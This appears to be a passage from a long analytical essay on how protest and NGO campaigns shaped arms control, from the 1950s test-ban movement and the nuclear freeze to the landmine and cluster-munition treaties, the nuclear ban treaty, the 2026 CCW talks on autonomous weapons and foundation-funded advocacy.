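In March 1954 an American hydrogen bomb test in the Pacific dropped radioactive fallout on inhabited islands and on the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. Fallout from such tests spread around the world and got into milk, which gave people far from any test site a personal reason to object. Scientists told the public what was in the milk. The chemist Linus Pauling collected more than 9,000 scientists' signatures for a test ban and presented them to the United Nations in January 1958. The National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy (SANE), founded in 1957, organised the wider public.

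President Dwight Eisenhower was willing to explore arms control, but he preferred proposals such as "Atoms for Peace", a plan for sharing civilian nuclear technology. Halting nuclear tests did not appeal to him. Knopf finds that protest at home and abroad convinced the administration that any talks would have to give testing priority. The protesters therefore influenced the subject of negotiation as well as the decision to negotiate.

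The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, increased the pressure in March 1958 by announcing that the Soviet Union would stop testing, an example of a foreign government appealing to American protesters. That summer, Western and Soviet-bloc scientists met in Geneva at their governments' request and agreed that a network of monitoring stations could detect most tests. The day after the meeting ended, Eisenhower offered to suspend American tests. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union all stopped testing that autumn, and none resumed until the Soviet Union did in September 1961.

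Eisenhower also had military reasons to stop testing, and Ford lists several from Knopf's account. American scientists had concluded that a ban would not put the United States at a disadvantage, and advisers thought that another round of Soviet tests might let Moscow correct a fault in its hydrogen bomb. The United States was also learning to test underground. Ford takes this as proof that Eisenhower did not give in to protest. He mistakenly has Eisenhower accepting the 1963 treaty, which Kennedy signed more than two years after Eisenhower left office. But the military reasons are relevant to the 1958 halt, and they fit Knopf's view better than Ford allows. Protest helps explain why Eisenhower was considering a halt at all, and the advice he received helps explain why he agreed to one.

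Scientists influenced the decision from both outside and inside government. Pauling and others made fallout a public issue, while government advisers told the president that he could safely give the public some of what it wanted. The advisers probably had more effect on the timing, but they would have had less reason to study the question without Pauling and the other scientists who raised it publicly.

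Kennedy and Khrushchev at first sought a ban on all tests but could not agree on inspections. Kennedy insisted on seven a year, and Khrushchev would allow no more than three. In the summer of 1963 they avoided the problem by leaving out underground tests, and with Britain they banned tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. The main alternative to protest as an explanation for the treaty is the Cuban missile crisis, which had frightened both leaders the previous October. Campaigners played a clearer part in ratification. Norman Cousins, one of SANE's founders, helped to run a citizens' committee for the treaty with Kennedy's encouragement, and the Senate approved it by 80 votes to 19.

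The treaty ended most of the fallout but not the tests. Meyer notes that the number of tests rose after 1963 because the superpowers moved them underground. The public lost interest once the danger of contaminated milk had passed, and weapons designers continued their work with much less opposition. The treaty was a success for public health, but those who hoped it would stop the arms race might reasonably call it a failure.

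### A freeze for both sides

The next large movement began in December 1979, when Randall Forsberg, a defence researcher, told a meeting of peace groups that they should stop asking the United States to halt its nuclear programmes alone. Her "Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race", which the groups published the following April, proposed that both superpowers stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and stop building new missiles and aircraft designed to carry them. The proposal was simple enough to fit on a ballot paper, and because it would apply equally to the Soviet Union, opponents found it harder to describe as surrender.

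The freeze movement spread quickly. In *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, Wittner reports that 59 of 62 towns in western Massachusetts voted for a freeze in November 1980, as did 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings in March 1982. That June, protesters filled Central Park in New York. Wittner puts the crowd at nearly a million; *Freeze!*, an Arms Control Association review of a history of the movement, puts it at about 750,000. In the autumn, freeze proposals won in nine of the ten states that voted on them. Together with local votes, these covered about a third of the American electorate. In five polls taken in 1983, support for a freeze averaged 72 per cent.

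The freeze campaign had more difficulty in Congress. David Cortright, who directed SANE at the time, describes how a 16-line resolution grew to 152 lines as members added qualifications. The call for an immediate halt became a request that the president decide "when and how" to seek one. The House passed this version by 278 votes to 149 in May 1983, after Representative Leon Panetta had told his colleagues that hawks and doves could both read into it whatever they liked. The resolution was not binding, and the Senate rejected a similar measure. The Democrats put the freeze in their 1984 platform. Most Americans supported it, but evidently not strongly enough to vote against Reagan, who opposed it and won 49 states.

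### What Reagan changed

Reagan's officials took the movement seriously. David Gergen, the White House communications director, recalled a widespread view that the freeze was "a dagger pointed at the heart" of the defence programme. Robert McFarlane, later national security adviser, told Wittner that he had feared for the missile budget in Congress and for the 1984 election. McFarlane chaired an interagency group whose job was to oppose the freeze in public, which *The SDI a further challenge for the US anti nuclear movement* calls the Nuclear Arms Control Information Policy Group.

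White House files from the time support these recollections. An index in the Reagan Library's *Nuclear Freeze/Nuclear Policy (3)* (2021) lists memos that William Clark, then national security adviser, sent to the president and his chief of staff in April 1982, though the library has withheld the memos. Clark also wrote to Reagan about *Soviet Influence in the Freeze Movement* after the president told reporters that foreign agents had helped to start it. The FBI found no evidence that Moscow directed or manipulated the movement. *A Force to be Reckoned With*, by the historian Henry Maar, uses other internal papers to show how worried the administration was. But officials can worry about a movement without changing policy because of it, so the order of events matters.

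| Date | Freeze campaign | Reagan administration |
|---|---|---|
| July 1981 | Local organising | White House staff discuss how to open strategic arms talks |
| November 1981 | Campaign still spreading | Reagan proposes removing all intermediate-range missiles from Europe |
| March 1982 | Vermont votes; senators announce a freeze resolution | Officials organise against the freeze |
| April 1982 | Campaign for the resolution | Reagan says a nuclear war "cannot be won" |
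| May–June 1982 | New York rally | Reagan announces his proposal for strategic arms cuts; talks open |
| Autumn 1982 | Wins in nine states | Reagan says foreign agents helped to start the campaign |
| Late 1983 | Press coverage falls | New American missiles reach Europe; Soviet negotiators leave the talks |

The change in language is the easiest to connect to the movement. Early in Reagan's term, officials had talked of being able to "prevail" in a nuclear war. On 17 April 1982, a few weeks after the senators announced their resolution, Reagan told radio listeners that such a war "cannot be won and must never be fought". In the same address he told people protesting against nuclear war, "I'm with you." Peterson, in an article on the White House's response, finds that advisers wanted to present Reagan as a peacemaker but never considered supporting the movement itself. The new language may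 have started as public relations, but Reagan kept using it, and it later made his meetings with Gorbachev easier to explain to his own supporters.

It is less certain that the freeze brought Reagan to the negotiating table. Knopf argues that the administration wanted to delay talks until it had rebuilt the American arsenal and that the freeze forced it to start earlier. However, in an internal memo of 29 July 1981, *Preliminary START Discussions*, Pipes (1981) was scornful of the previous decade's arms talks but was already considering how to open new ones on strategic weapons, known as START. So the administration was thinking about talks before the freeze reached its peak. It moved quickly in the spring of 1982, when the National Security Council discussed START on 3 May and Reagan announced his proposal six days later. The freeze probably brought the talks forward, but nobody can say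 by how long without knowing when they would otherwise have begun.

*The Strategic Concept*, a chapter in a biography of the arms negotiator Paul Nitze, quotes a colleague's October 1984 account of a conversation with him shortly before the election. Nitze doubted that any worthwhile agreement was possible, but he thought it necessary to engage Moscow for the sake of American public opinion and relations with allies. This is strong evidence for Knopf's claim about the agenda, because it comes from a private conversation at the time. It also shows that a movement may gain little when a government agrees to talk.

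### What stayed in the weapons programme

The protesters had little influence on Reagan's opening terms. According to Ford, the June 1982 proposal would have limited each side to 110 of the largest land-based missiles. The Soviet Union had more than 300 heavy SS-18s and would have had to scrap most of them, while the United States could still have built all 100 of its planned MX missiles, each able to carry ten warheads.

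The Carter administration planned to deploy 200 MX missiles on a mobile system across 25,000 square miles of Utah and Nevada. Opposition from ranchers, the Mormon church and others in the region helped to stop that system. In December 1982 Congress held up the money for producing the missile. Cockburn and Ridgeway (1983), in *The Freeze Movement Versus Reagan*, wrote that no modern president had previously lost a vote on an important weapons appropriation. After further votes, Congress limited the number of missiles to 50. Cortright attributes the whole reduction from 200 to the campaign. But Reagan had already lowered the planned number to 100 by 1982, so the campaign has a better claim to the cut from 100 to 50 than to the cut from 200 to 100.

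The MX votes also affected the arms talks in a way the protesters had not planned. Some members of Congress, including Representative Al Gore and Senator William Cohen, offered to support the missile if Reagan negotiated more seriously. Cortright reports that by late 1983 the administration had accepted their proposals for a more flexible position. This closely matches Knopf's mechanism of a changed coalition in Congress. Disarmament groups' pressure had given these members bargaining power, but the groups opposed the bargain because the members used that power to obtain concessions in exchange for supporting the missile.

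Most of the build-up went ahead. New American missiles arrived in Western Europe in 1983, the first MX missiles entered service in 1986, and nuclear tests continued even after the House voted to restrict them. In August 2025 the State Department published another volume of records, covering 1985 to 1988. Wilson (2025), in *Power and Peril in Reagan's Last Cold War Chapter*, says it focuses on Reagan's pursuit of missile defence and the modernisation of his strategic forces.

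### Who deserves the credit for 1987?

Wittner credits the protesters with the most influence. He argues that the freeze movement and its allies abroad, together with Gorbachev, left Reagan and his successor little choice but to disarm. His evidence includes the memoirs of George Shultz, Reagan's secretary of state, who recalled Reagan suggesting in the autumn of 1983 that, if arms control remained an issue, he should go to the Soviet leader and propose abolishing nuclear weapons. Wittner also quotes Gorbachev, who said in 1988 that his "new thinking" had absorbed the demands of antiwar organisations. Gorbachev may have meant it, but he was also trying to win over the Western public, and he could praise its peace movements without conceding anything.

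Wittner overstates the freeze campaign's success when he writes that it had achieved its objectives by the early 1990s. The campaign had asked the superpowers to freeze their arsenals at 1980 levels, but they kept building for most of the decade. They made deep cuts later, after their relations had improved.

Ford argues almost the opposite, that the 1987 treaty was possible only because Reagan ignored the protesters and deployed missiles in Europe, which gave the Soviet Union something to gain by giving up its own. The terms of the treaty support him, since both sides scrapped this whole category of missile, and Moscow would have had much less reason to do so if NATO had never deployed. But the Soviet Union first responded to the deployment by walking out of the talks. The treaty came four years later, under Gorbachev, who wanted to spend less on weapons and dropped his demand for limits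 on American missile defence. The deployment helps explain what he received in return, but it does not explain why he accepted a bargain that his predecessors had refused.

Alliance politics offers another explanation, particularly for the start of the missile talks. Wittner acknowledges in *The Surprising Effect of the Nuclear Freeze Movement* that West European leaders were pressing Reagan to negotiate in early 1981, before most Americans had heard of the freeze. In November, partly in response, Reagan proposed removing all the missiles. According to Wittner's *Reagan and Nuclear Disarmament*, some officials later said the proposal's drafters had expected Moscow to refuse. But the European leaders faced large protests at home, so their pressure on Reagan may itself have been partly a result of protest.

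Records from the time best support something close to Knopf's later conclusion. The freeze movement changed how Reagan talked about nuclear war and probably hastened the START talks, and pressure in Congress made his position more flexible. None of this shows that the movement produced the 1987 treaty. Knopf and Ford disagree less than Ford suggests, because Knopf mainly explains why governments start talks and Ford mainly explains why they reach agreement.

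Ford also complains more broadly that protest weakens democracies but not dictatorships. His best example is the neutron bomb, a weapon designed to kill more by radiation than by blast. President Jimmy Carter postponed its production in 1978 after a campaign that Moscow had secretly encouraged. Ford therefore accepts that protest can change a president's decision. But Carter also secretly ordered components that technicians could assemble within 48 hours, and Reagan later ordered full production. The protesters therefore won less than Carter's announcement suggested.

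### Winning an election in New Zealand

New Zealand's campaigners won a law banning nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships from the country's ports. From 1976, the Peace Squadron used small private boats to try to block harbours when American warships visited. Other campaigners persuaded councils, schools and workplaces to declare themselves nuclear-free. Temocin (2021), in *From protest to politics*, reports that about two-thirds of the population lived in areas declared nuclear-free by the 1984 election. The declarations had no power over the navy, but they showed politicians how widespread anti-nuclear feeling was.

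In New Zealand's 1984 election, three of the four main parties, which together won 63.4 per cent of the vote, took an anti-nuclear position. The winning Labour Party had promised to ban nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships, and wrote the ban into law in 1987. In July 1985 French agents sank the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in Auckland, where it was preparing to protest against French nuclear tests. The sinking made the policy easier to defend.

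Most of Temocin's interviews were with activists, who may overrate their own part. The 63.4 per cent also includes people who voted on the economy or simply wanted a change of government. Temocin mentions the political scientist Ramesh Thakur, who questioned whether Labour's policy reflected what the public wanted. Even so, the route from protest to policy is much easier to follow than in the American cases, because the campaigners won over a party that then won an election on a public promise and kept it.

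Like New Zealand's anti-nuclear movement, the freeze campaign won the support of a major party, but the Democrats lost the 1984 presidential election. Even a Democratic president would have needed Soviet agreement for a freeze and two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty. New Zealand had a single-chamber parliament and didn't need another country's agreement to close its ports to nuclear-armed and nuclear-powered ships, although the United States withdrew its security guarantees in response.

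### The 1990s campaign against nuclear doctrine

After the Cold War, American NGOs wanted more than a freeze. They wanted the nuclear powers to change their doctrine on what the weapons were for and when a government might use them, and in some cases to commit to abolition. Cathleen Fisher, who directed a programme on eliminating weapons of mass destruction at the Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, reviewed the campaign. She concluded that NGOs had won important victories on nonproliferation but had failed to fundamentally change the doctrine of the United States or other nuclear powers. Her verdict on doctrine carries some weight because her own programme was part of the effort.

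The difference probably has a lot to do with what the US government already wanted. Stopping other countries from getting nuclear weapons was American policy, so NGOs could help officials do something they favoured. In 1995 the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty extended it indefinitely, and the following year a treaty banning all nuclear tests opened for signature. To change nuclear doctrine, NGOs would have had to persuade the same officials, and the armed forces, that their own plans were wrong. They also had no mass protests behind them, because few Americans were frightened enough to march once the Soviet Union was gone, and no member of Congress expected to lose a seat over targeting policy.

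Even the nonproliferation gains were vulnerable. On 13 October 1999 the Senate rejected the test-ban treaty. *An Invitation to Struggle* (Bower, 2008) says many considered this the worst foreign-policy defeat of Bill Clinton's presidency. Kennedy had presented his treaty to senators as a way to get fallout out of children's milk, but Clinton had no comparable argument for banning underground explosions.

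## Treaty campaigns, from landmines to autonomous weapons

The Senate's 1999 vote against the test-ban treaty affected every country, because the treaty cannot enter into force without the United States. Campaigners against landmines had avoided this problem in December 1997, when 122 states signed a ban on anti-personnel mines that could take effect without any major power's consent. The United States, Russia and China did not join. NGOs have since tried much the same approach with cluster munitions, nuclear weapons and autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human action.

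### How the method works

These campaigns start with the harm a weapon does to people. Doctors and aid workers who treated mine victims described farmers and children losing their legs years after a war had ended. Generals could easily show that mines were useful, but officials now had to show that they were useful enough to justify those injuries, which was harder.

NGOs cannot propose a treaty, so they look for governments that will. The best partners, such as Canada, Norway, Austria and Mexico, have capable diplomats and little need for the weapon. NGOs supply research, survivors' testimony and draft language, and they press reluctant governments at home while their partners negotiate.

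Campaigners then need a forum. States normally discuss such weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty to which members add protocols on particular weapons. Its 128 members decide by consensus, so any one can block a decision. If that happens, a sympathetic government can call its own conference, where a two-thirds majority can adopt a text.

A treaty made this way binds only the states that join, often those that need the weapon least. Campaigners therefore also rely on stigma, hoping that a ban will make even non-members hesitate to use the weapon, sell it or invest in it. The effect of this stigma is the hardest part to prove, since an army may stop using a weapon simply because it has a better one.

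### Landmines and cluster munitions

Six NGOs founded the International Campaign to Ban Landmines in October 1992. They first sought a ban through the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), whose members agreed in May 1996 only to tighter restrictions on mines. That October, Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised a conference in Ottawa by inviting the delegates to return within fourteen months to sign a treaty banning them. Negotiators finished the text in Oslo the following September. The United States asked for exceptions, including one for Korea, and left when the other governments refused. Because the talks did not require consensus, it could not hold up the treaty until it got them.

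Britain and France, two of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council, joined the treaty. Many armies already doubted that mines were worth using, which made the ban easier to accept. But the campaign and Axworthy's deadline explain much better than those doubts why governments went from restrictions to a complete ban in a year and a half.

Treaty members have destroyed more than 50 million stockpiled mines, and the legal trade has almost ended. The United States has hardly used anti-personnel mines since 1991. The treaty does not fully explain American restraint, since Congress stopped exports in October 1992, five years before any state signed it. One of the campaign's founding groups, an organisation of Vietnam veterans, had worked with the senator behind that measure, so the restraint is more plausibly attributed to the campaigners than to the treaty. American policy on using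 mines has been less stable. President Obama restricted their use to Korea in 2014, President Trump lifted the restriction in 2020, and President Biden restored it in 2022 and then sent mines to Ukraine in 2024. Russia, which like the United States is not a member, has laid mines across large parts of Ukraine.

Cluster munitions scatter many small bombs over a wide area, and those that fail to explode can kill people long afterwards, as mines do. NGOs formed a coalition against cluster munitions in 2003. In November 2006 the CCW's members again failed to agree to negotiate a treaty, and Norway announced on the last day of their conference that it would start its own talks. Governments adopted a ban in Dublin in May 2008 and signed it in December.

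Britain, France, Germany and Japan joined this treaty too. The negotiators allowed members to fight alongside non-members that still use cluster munitions, so that such allies of the United States would join. The United States had promised to give up its less reliable cluster munitions by the end of 2018, but it dropped the promise in 2017 and began sending cluster munitions to Ukraine in 2023. The stigma did have some commercial effect. Textron, the last American manufacturer, stopped making them in 2016 and said that politics had made export approvals hard to get.

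In 2011 the United States backed a weaker CCW protocol that would have allowed newer cluster munitions. It failed because about fifty governments, most of them supporters of the ban, refused to accept it. The consensus rule can therefore block proposals from the major powers as well as from their critics.

### When members leave

In March 2025 the defence ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland jointly recommended leaving the landmine treaty, citing the threat from Russia. All four have since left, and so has Finland. Ukraine declared in July 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, although the treaty has no provision for suspension and does not let a state at war complete a withdrawal until the fighting ends. Lithuania also left the cluster-munitions treaty in March 2025, the first country to do so. About 160 states remain in the landmine treaty and about 110 in the cluster-munitions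 treaty.

The departures suggest that stigma had changed these governments' behaviour more than their armed forces' views of mines. Finland and Poland joined only in 2012, when a Russian invasion looked unlikely, and left once it seemed possible. Supporters of the treaties can reply that these governments asked their parliaments to approve withdrawal because they felt bound by the ban. The five had destroyed their stocks and kept to the ban for years, including the first three years of full-scale war in Ukraine. Norway, which also borders Russia, chose to stay in the treaty.

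The treaties have therefore restrained their members for long periods, but the restraint weakened where governments feared attack by a stronger neighbour that had never joined. Campaigners for a new treaty that does not include Russia should expect the same difficulty.

### A nuclear ban without nuclear states

The anti-nuclear coalition ICAN had helped get governments to discuss the humanitarian effects of nuclear explosions, but it still needed a forum that could turn that discussion into law, because the members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty also work by consensus. In December 2016, the UN General Assembly approved a proposal by Austria, Mexico and several other states to start negotiations under rules that allowed majority voting. On 7 July 2017, 122 states adopted the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons.

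The Netherlands was the only NATO member to take part in the 2017 UN negotiations on a treaty banning nuclear weapons. Its government attended partly because a citizens' petition had led parliament to press for it. However, Dutch campaigners did not change the government's position, and it voted against the treaty.

More than 70 states have joined the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons. None belongs to NATO, and nearly all had already promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty never to acquire nuclear weapons. Because no member has nuclear weapons, the prohibition treaty has not directly removed any warheads. ICAN and its supporters argue that it works indirectly, by influencing investors, allies and norms.

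Some evidence supports the argument about investors. In January 2018, six months after the treaty's adoption, the large Dutch pension fund ABP said it would sell its holdings in companies that make nuclear weapons. But Norway's state fund had excluded such companies years before, so investors could reach the same decision without a treaty. Selling shares also transfers them to another owner, and the manufacturers earn their money from government contracts. ICAN itself estimates that the nine nuclear-armed states spent about $100 billion on these weapons in 2024, which gives no sign that divestment is making them harder to build.

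American officials did take the possible effect on allies seriously. In October 2016 the United States sent NATO members a paper warning that a ban could interfere with nuclear planning and the movement of American forces, and urged them to vote against negotiations rather than abstain. The warning is useful evidence because it came from the treaty's opponents. But the effects they feared have mostly not occurred. Germany, Norway, Belgium and the Netherlands sent observers to the first meeting of the treaty's members in 2022, but no NATO state sent any in 2025. Sweden voted for the treaty, decided in 2019 not to sign it, and joined NATO in 2024.

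The effect on norms is harder to measure. In June 2022 the treaty's members condemned all nuclear threats, and that November the leaders of the G20, a group of large economies that includes Russia, declared the use or threat of nuclear weapons "inadmissible". The treaty's members spoke first, but no public record links the G20's wording to the treaty, and China and India had their own reasons to discourage Russian threats over Ukraine. In the experiment by Herzog, Baron and Gibbons, arguments against the treaty reduced Americans' support for it, so campaigners cannot count on voters in the nuclear-armed states either. On present evidence, the treaty has influenced some investors and possibly some diplomatic wording. As far as outsiders can tell, no nuclear-armed state has changed its arsenal or plans because of it.

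| | Landmines | Cluster munitions | Nuclear weapons | Autonomous weapons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading governments | Canada, Norway, Austria | Norway, Ireland, Austria | Austria, Mexico, Brazil | Austria, Brazil, Mexico |
| Forum | Separate conference | Separate conference | UN General Assembly | CCW |
| From campaign launch to treaty | 5 years | 5 years | 10 years | No treaty after 13 years |
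| Major military powers that joined | Britain, France | Britain, France | None | No treaty to join |
| Change among non-members | Trade almost ended; little US use | One US maker stopped; limits later dropped | Some divestment; arsenals unaffected | No ban to respond to |

### Thirteen years on autonomous weapons

NGOs launched the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots in London in April 2013. They had to argue mostly from harm that had not happened yet, so it was hard to begin by documenting harm, as such campaigns usually do. They had one encouraging precedent in the protocol banning blinding laser weapons, which the CCW's members adopted in 1995 before any army had used them, and which the United States, Russia and China all later joined. But blinding lasers mattered little to the major powers, whereas autonomy could improve almost every weapon they own.

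Only seven months after the campaign's launch, the CCW's members agreed to discuss autonomous weapons, although a UN human-rights investigator had also called for a moratorium in the meantime. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* records informal meetings in 2014, 2015 and 2016, followed by the creation of a Group of Governmental Experts. Any member state can take part in the group, and it too works by consensus. The Pentagon issued its directive on autonomous weapons in 2012, before the campaign began, so the directive was not a result of the campaign.

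Many of the arguments made in 2026 were already familiar five years earlier. When the CCW's previous review conference failed to start negotiations in 2021, the campaign accused a minority including the United States and Russia of using the consensus rule to hold the majority hostage, in a press release republished by UNA-UK, a member group. Verity Coyle, then at Amnesty International, said it was time for a process outside the CCW, like those on landmines and cluster munitions, according to Amnesty International UK. No government started one. Instead, CCW members told the expert group in 2023 to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding what kind of instrument, according to a CCW (2025) document.

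The group's Dutch chair spent the next three years revising a draft. In September 2025 Brazil told the group on behalf of 42 countries that the text was good enough to start negotiating from. A year later, Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) counted more than 70 states in support. The experts finished on 5 September 2026. Human Rights Watch (2026) called their final report "significantly watered down", but noted that a record number of states now supported negotiations on binding rules.

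The experts did agree on several points, according to a Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). A responsible human chain of command should oversee the weapons. States should place suitable limits on the types of target and on the area and duration of an operation, and make it possible to stop the weapon where feasible. They should also guard against biased data and against operators trusting the machine too readily. Responsibility for an attack cannot pass to a machine. The definition excludes a weapon if the attack's planners choose the specific target and the time of the strike.

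Most of this applies existing law to a new kind of weapon. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which helps develop the laws of war, objected that the experts had not agreed on what to forbid. It wanted to ban autonomous weapons whose behaviour users cannot predict, as well as those that target people. The ban on unpredictable weapons had wide support but was dropped from the final text.

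### What governments wanted in Geneva

The CCW's seventh review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, had called for a binding agreement by the end of that year. Governments arrived with three main proposals.

Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama wanted a new binding protocol drafted within a year. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reported that Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, proposed a slower timetable for drafting it. The United States proposed a non-binding document.

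| Proposal | Instrument | Deadline | Meeting time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven states | Binding protocol | 2027 | 25 days in 2027 |
| Schialer | Binding protocol | 2028 | 15 days a year |
| United States | Non-binding document | First version by end of 2029 | 10 days a year |
| Adopted decision | Left open | 2028 | 10 days a year |

Support for a treaty was broad. On 29 October, 163 states voted in a General Assembly committee for a resolution urging the CCW's members to move to negotiations. The United States, Russia, Israel, North Korea and Belarus voted against, and nine states, including China, abstained. But the resolution referred to an instrument, not specifically a binding one, so a government could vote for it without wanting binding rules. Jurist reports that during the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating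 one. This lower number better indicates how many states might join a treaty, though it comes from the campaign and includes governments that had promised only to consider one.

Resistance went beyond the two countries that campaigners usually blame. Two European Union diplomats told Politico that Britain, South Korea, Japan, Turkey and Israel also resisted binding rules, according to *'You cannot hold a machine accountable'* (Stanciuc, 2026). France wanted a document with both binding and non-binding parts, and Germany preferred the vaguer "international instrument". Some of these countries had joined the landmine and cluster-munitions treaties over American objections, but they seem less willing to do the same for weapons they expect to need.

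### The objecting governments' reasons

In a paper of 4 November the United States argued that governments could revise a non-binding document as technology and military practice changed, and could apply it without waiting for ratification. It also said that autonomous functions, properly used, can reduce the danger to civilians, and that nobody had shown a need for new legal limits. Its position in 2023 was similar. Breaking Defense (2023) described an American fear that a treaty would hold back useful and even life-saving applications in the countries that obeyed it.

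Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons. According to Jurist, it also cited its own earlier paper, in which it said that the talks must balance humanitarian concerns against states' defence interests.

Both countries do want a free hand, but these arguments still deserve a substantive answer. A weapon that recognises a military vehicle more reliably than a frightened soldier does might save lives, and a badly drafted ban could forbid it. The ICRC's two proposed bans are narrower, and neither would cover a system that is built to hit tanks and behaves predictably. The American objection to treaties is therefore strongest against a general ban, which most treaty supporters no longer seek.

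Existing law already forbids attacks on civilians, whatever the weapon. Treaty supporters reply that its drafters expected humans to judge the target and the likely harm to bystanders. The dispute is partly about whether a commander who sends out an autonomous weapon has made those judgements in advance, and the experts' report does not settle how specific the judgements must be.

### How consensus wore the text down

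Russia objected to the agenda on the first day and kept observers, including the European Union, out of the room. The delegates carried on informally but never adopted an agenda or rules of procedure for the conference itself.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes what happened to Schialer's proposal. Løvold writes for a newsletter published by Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but his account is unusually precise about the wording. By Thursday evening, all the important parts were in square brackets, which mark text that states have not agreed on. On Friday a "framework protocol" appeared, and hardly anyone seemed to know what it was. It became an ordinary protocol, then an instrument with binding and non-binding provisions that was presumed to be a protocol. The presumption was then dropped.

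At about two o'clock on Saturday morning, the draft still called for the experts to "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia's delegation reportedly objected to both phrases and had no instructions from Moscow to accept any negotiations. By half past three, the delegates had changed "negotiate" to "elaborate" and removed "prohibitions and restrictions". They announced a deal an hour later.

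When decisions require consensus, the states that mind failure least have the advantage. Russia would lose nothing if the talks failed, since armies would stay as free as before. The governments that wanted a treaty feared leaving empty-handed, as a Brazilian diplomat told Politico, and each concession looked better to them than no decision. The support of 98 states gave them very little bargaining power because they could not outvote Russia.

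The decision gives the expert group 2027 and 2028 to develop an instrument by consensus. Its legal nature remains open. The text must explain how the laws of war apply to lethal autonomous weapons and how states should implement those laws. The group must also consider whether the law needs further development. In 2028 it will report to the CCW's members and recommend what form the instrument should take, including whether they should adopt it as a binding protocol. It will meet for ten days a year, beginning on 1 March 2027.

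That is some progress on the 2023 mandate, because the experts can now write the document itself rather than only assemble elements for it. Løvold concludes that Russia and the United States got what they had sought. That seems right for Russia but slightly too strong for the United States, which had asked for an explicitly non-binding document and five years to produce it. The Americans got the ten days of meetings a year they wanted, the treaty supporters got Schialer's deadline, and neither side got its way on legal force. But because the group must also adopt its 2028 report by consensus, either Russia or the United States can block a binding protocol then.

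Campaigners were disappointed. Stop Killer Robots said that the mandate "fails to chart a clear path towards a legally binding instrument", as quoted in The New Indian Express' *Countries open path towards 'killer robots' pact* (2026). Coyle, by then at Human Rights Watch, also called the result disappointing. The ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of "a clear and immediate negotiation mandate". But the Swiss foreign ministry, whose ambassador had chaired the conference, called the result a "significant step forward" in a release reproduced in Ziegler's *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, praised a "significant achievement" but told reporters that the glass could be half full or half empty, according to ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026).

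### Whether to leave

Løvold thinks states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now look outside the CCW. They could ask the General Assembly to open negotiations, as with the nuclear ban, or a government could call its own conference, as Canada and Norway did. In either forum, a majority could adopt the ICRC's two bans even if Russia objected.

The obvious drawback is that the countries most likely to build the weapons would probably stay away. The Japanese report argues that if China, North Korea, Russia and the United States remained outside a treaty, Japan would accept limits that its neighbours did not. The governments that left the landmine treaty made a similar complaint about Russia. Moving the talks could also mean losing expertise. In a submission to the UN, the United States pointed out that delegations to the CCW's expert group routinely include people with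 military, technical and legal experience.

But a CCW protocol would bind only the states that chose to join it, so staying in Geneva does not guarantee a treaty that includes Russia either. The CCW does offer a chance that a major power will accept a text it helped to write, as happened with blinding lasers. That chance is worth waiting for only if Russia and the United States might eventually want some binding limit. Their conduct in November gives little sign that they might, although a two-year wait is short compared with the thirteen years already spent.

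Russia and the United States both apparently thought that a treaty they would never sign could still cause them trouble. Russia could have let the other states negotiate their protocol and then ignored it, but it worked all week to stop them. The United States similarly tried in 2016 to keep its allies away from the nuclear ban. Both governments may have overestimated the trouble, and blocking is so easy under a consensus rule that even a small worry would be reason enough.

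Autonomous weapons may be harder to stigmatise than mines. Anyone who finds a mine can photograph it and show that someone broke the rules. A drone that chose its own target may look exactly like one that a soldier steered, and differ only in software that its owner will not show to inspectors. Campaigners would need leaked records, captured equipment or a confession to show which it was. A treaty could still affect what its members buy and export, since their own officials know how the weapons work, but it would be much harder to shame a government that had not signed.

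## Foundation-funded campaigns and votes in Congress

The campaign against landmines could get its treaty without the United States, but groups that want to change American policy have to persuade officials in Washington, including Congress when the issue is a treaty or spending. Since the 1980s, a small number of foundations have paid for much of this work. These foundations write down what they hope to achieve, and Congress publishes its votes, so researchers can compare what outsiders wanted with what the government did more easily than in most of the field.

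### From a grant to a policy

A foundation usually starts with a "theory of change", a written chain of steps from its grants to the result it wants. In December 2015 the MacArthur Foundation approved one for its Nuclear Challenges programme, which aimed to get all countries to stop making highly enriched uranium and plutonium, the materials used in nuclear weapons, and eliminate existing stocks. ORS Impact's *Nuclear Challenges* (2020) sets out the steps. Grants would produce policy ideas, bring together officials and experts from rival countries, and train people to work in the field. Officials would learn of the ideas and adopt some of them. The treaties and norms that restrain nuclear weapons would become more stable by 2025, and governments would negotiate an agreement on the materials by 2030.

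The first steps of such a plan nearly always succeed, because a grantee can publish a paper or hold a meeting whatever governments do. The last steps depend on presidents and parliaments, so a foundation can report good progress for years even as its goal becomes less likely to be achieved.

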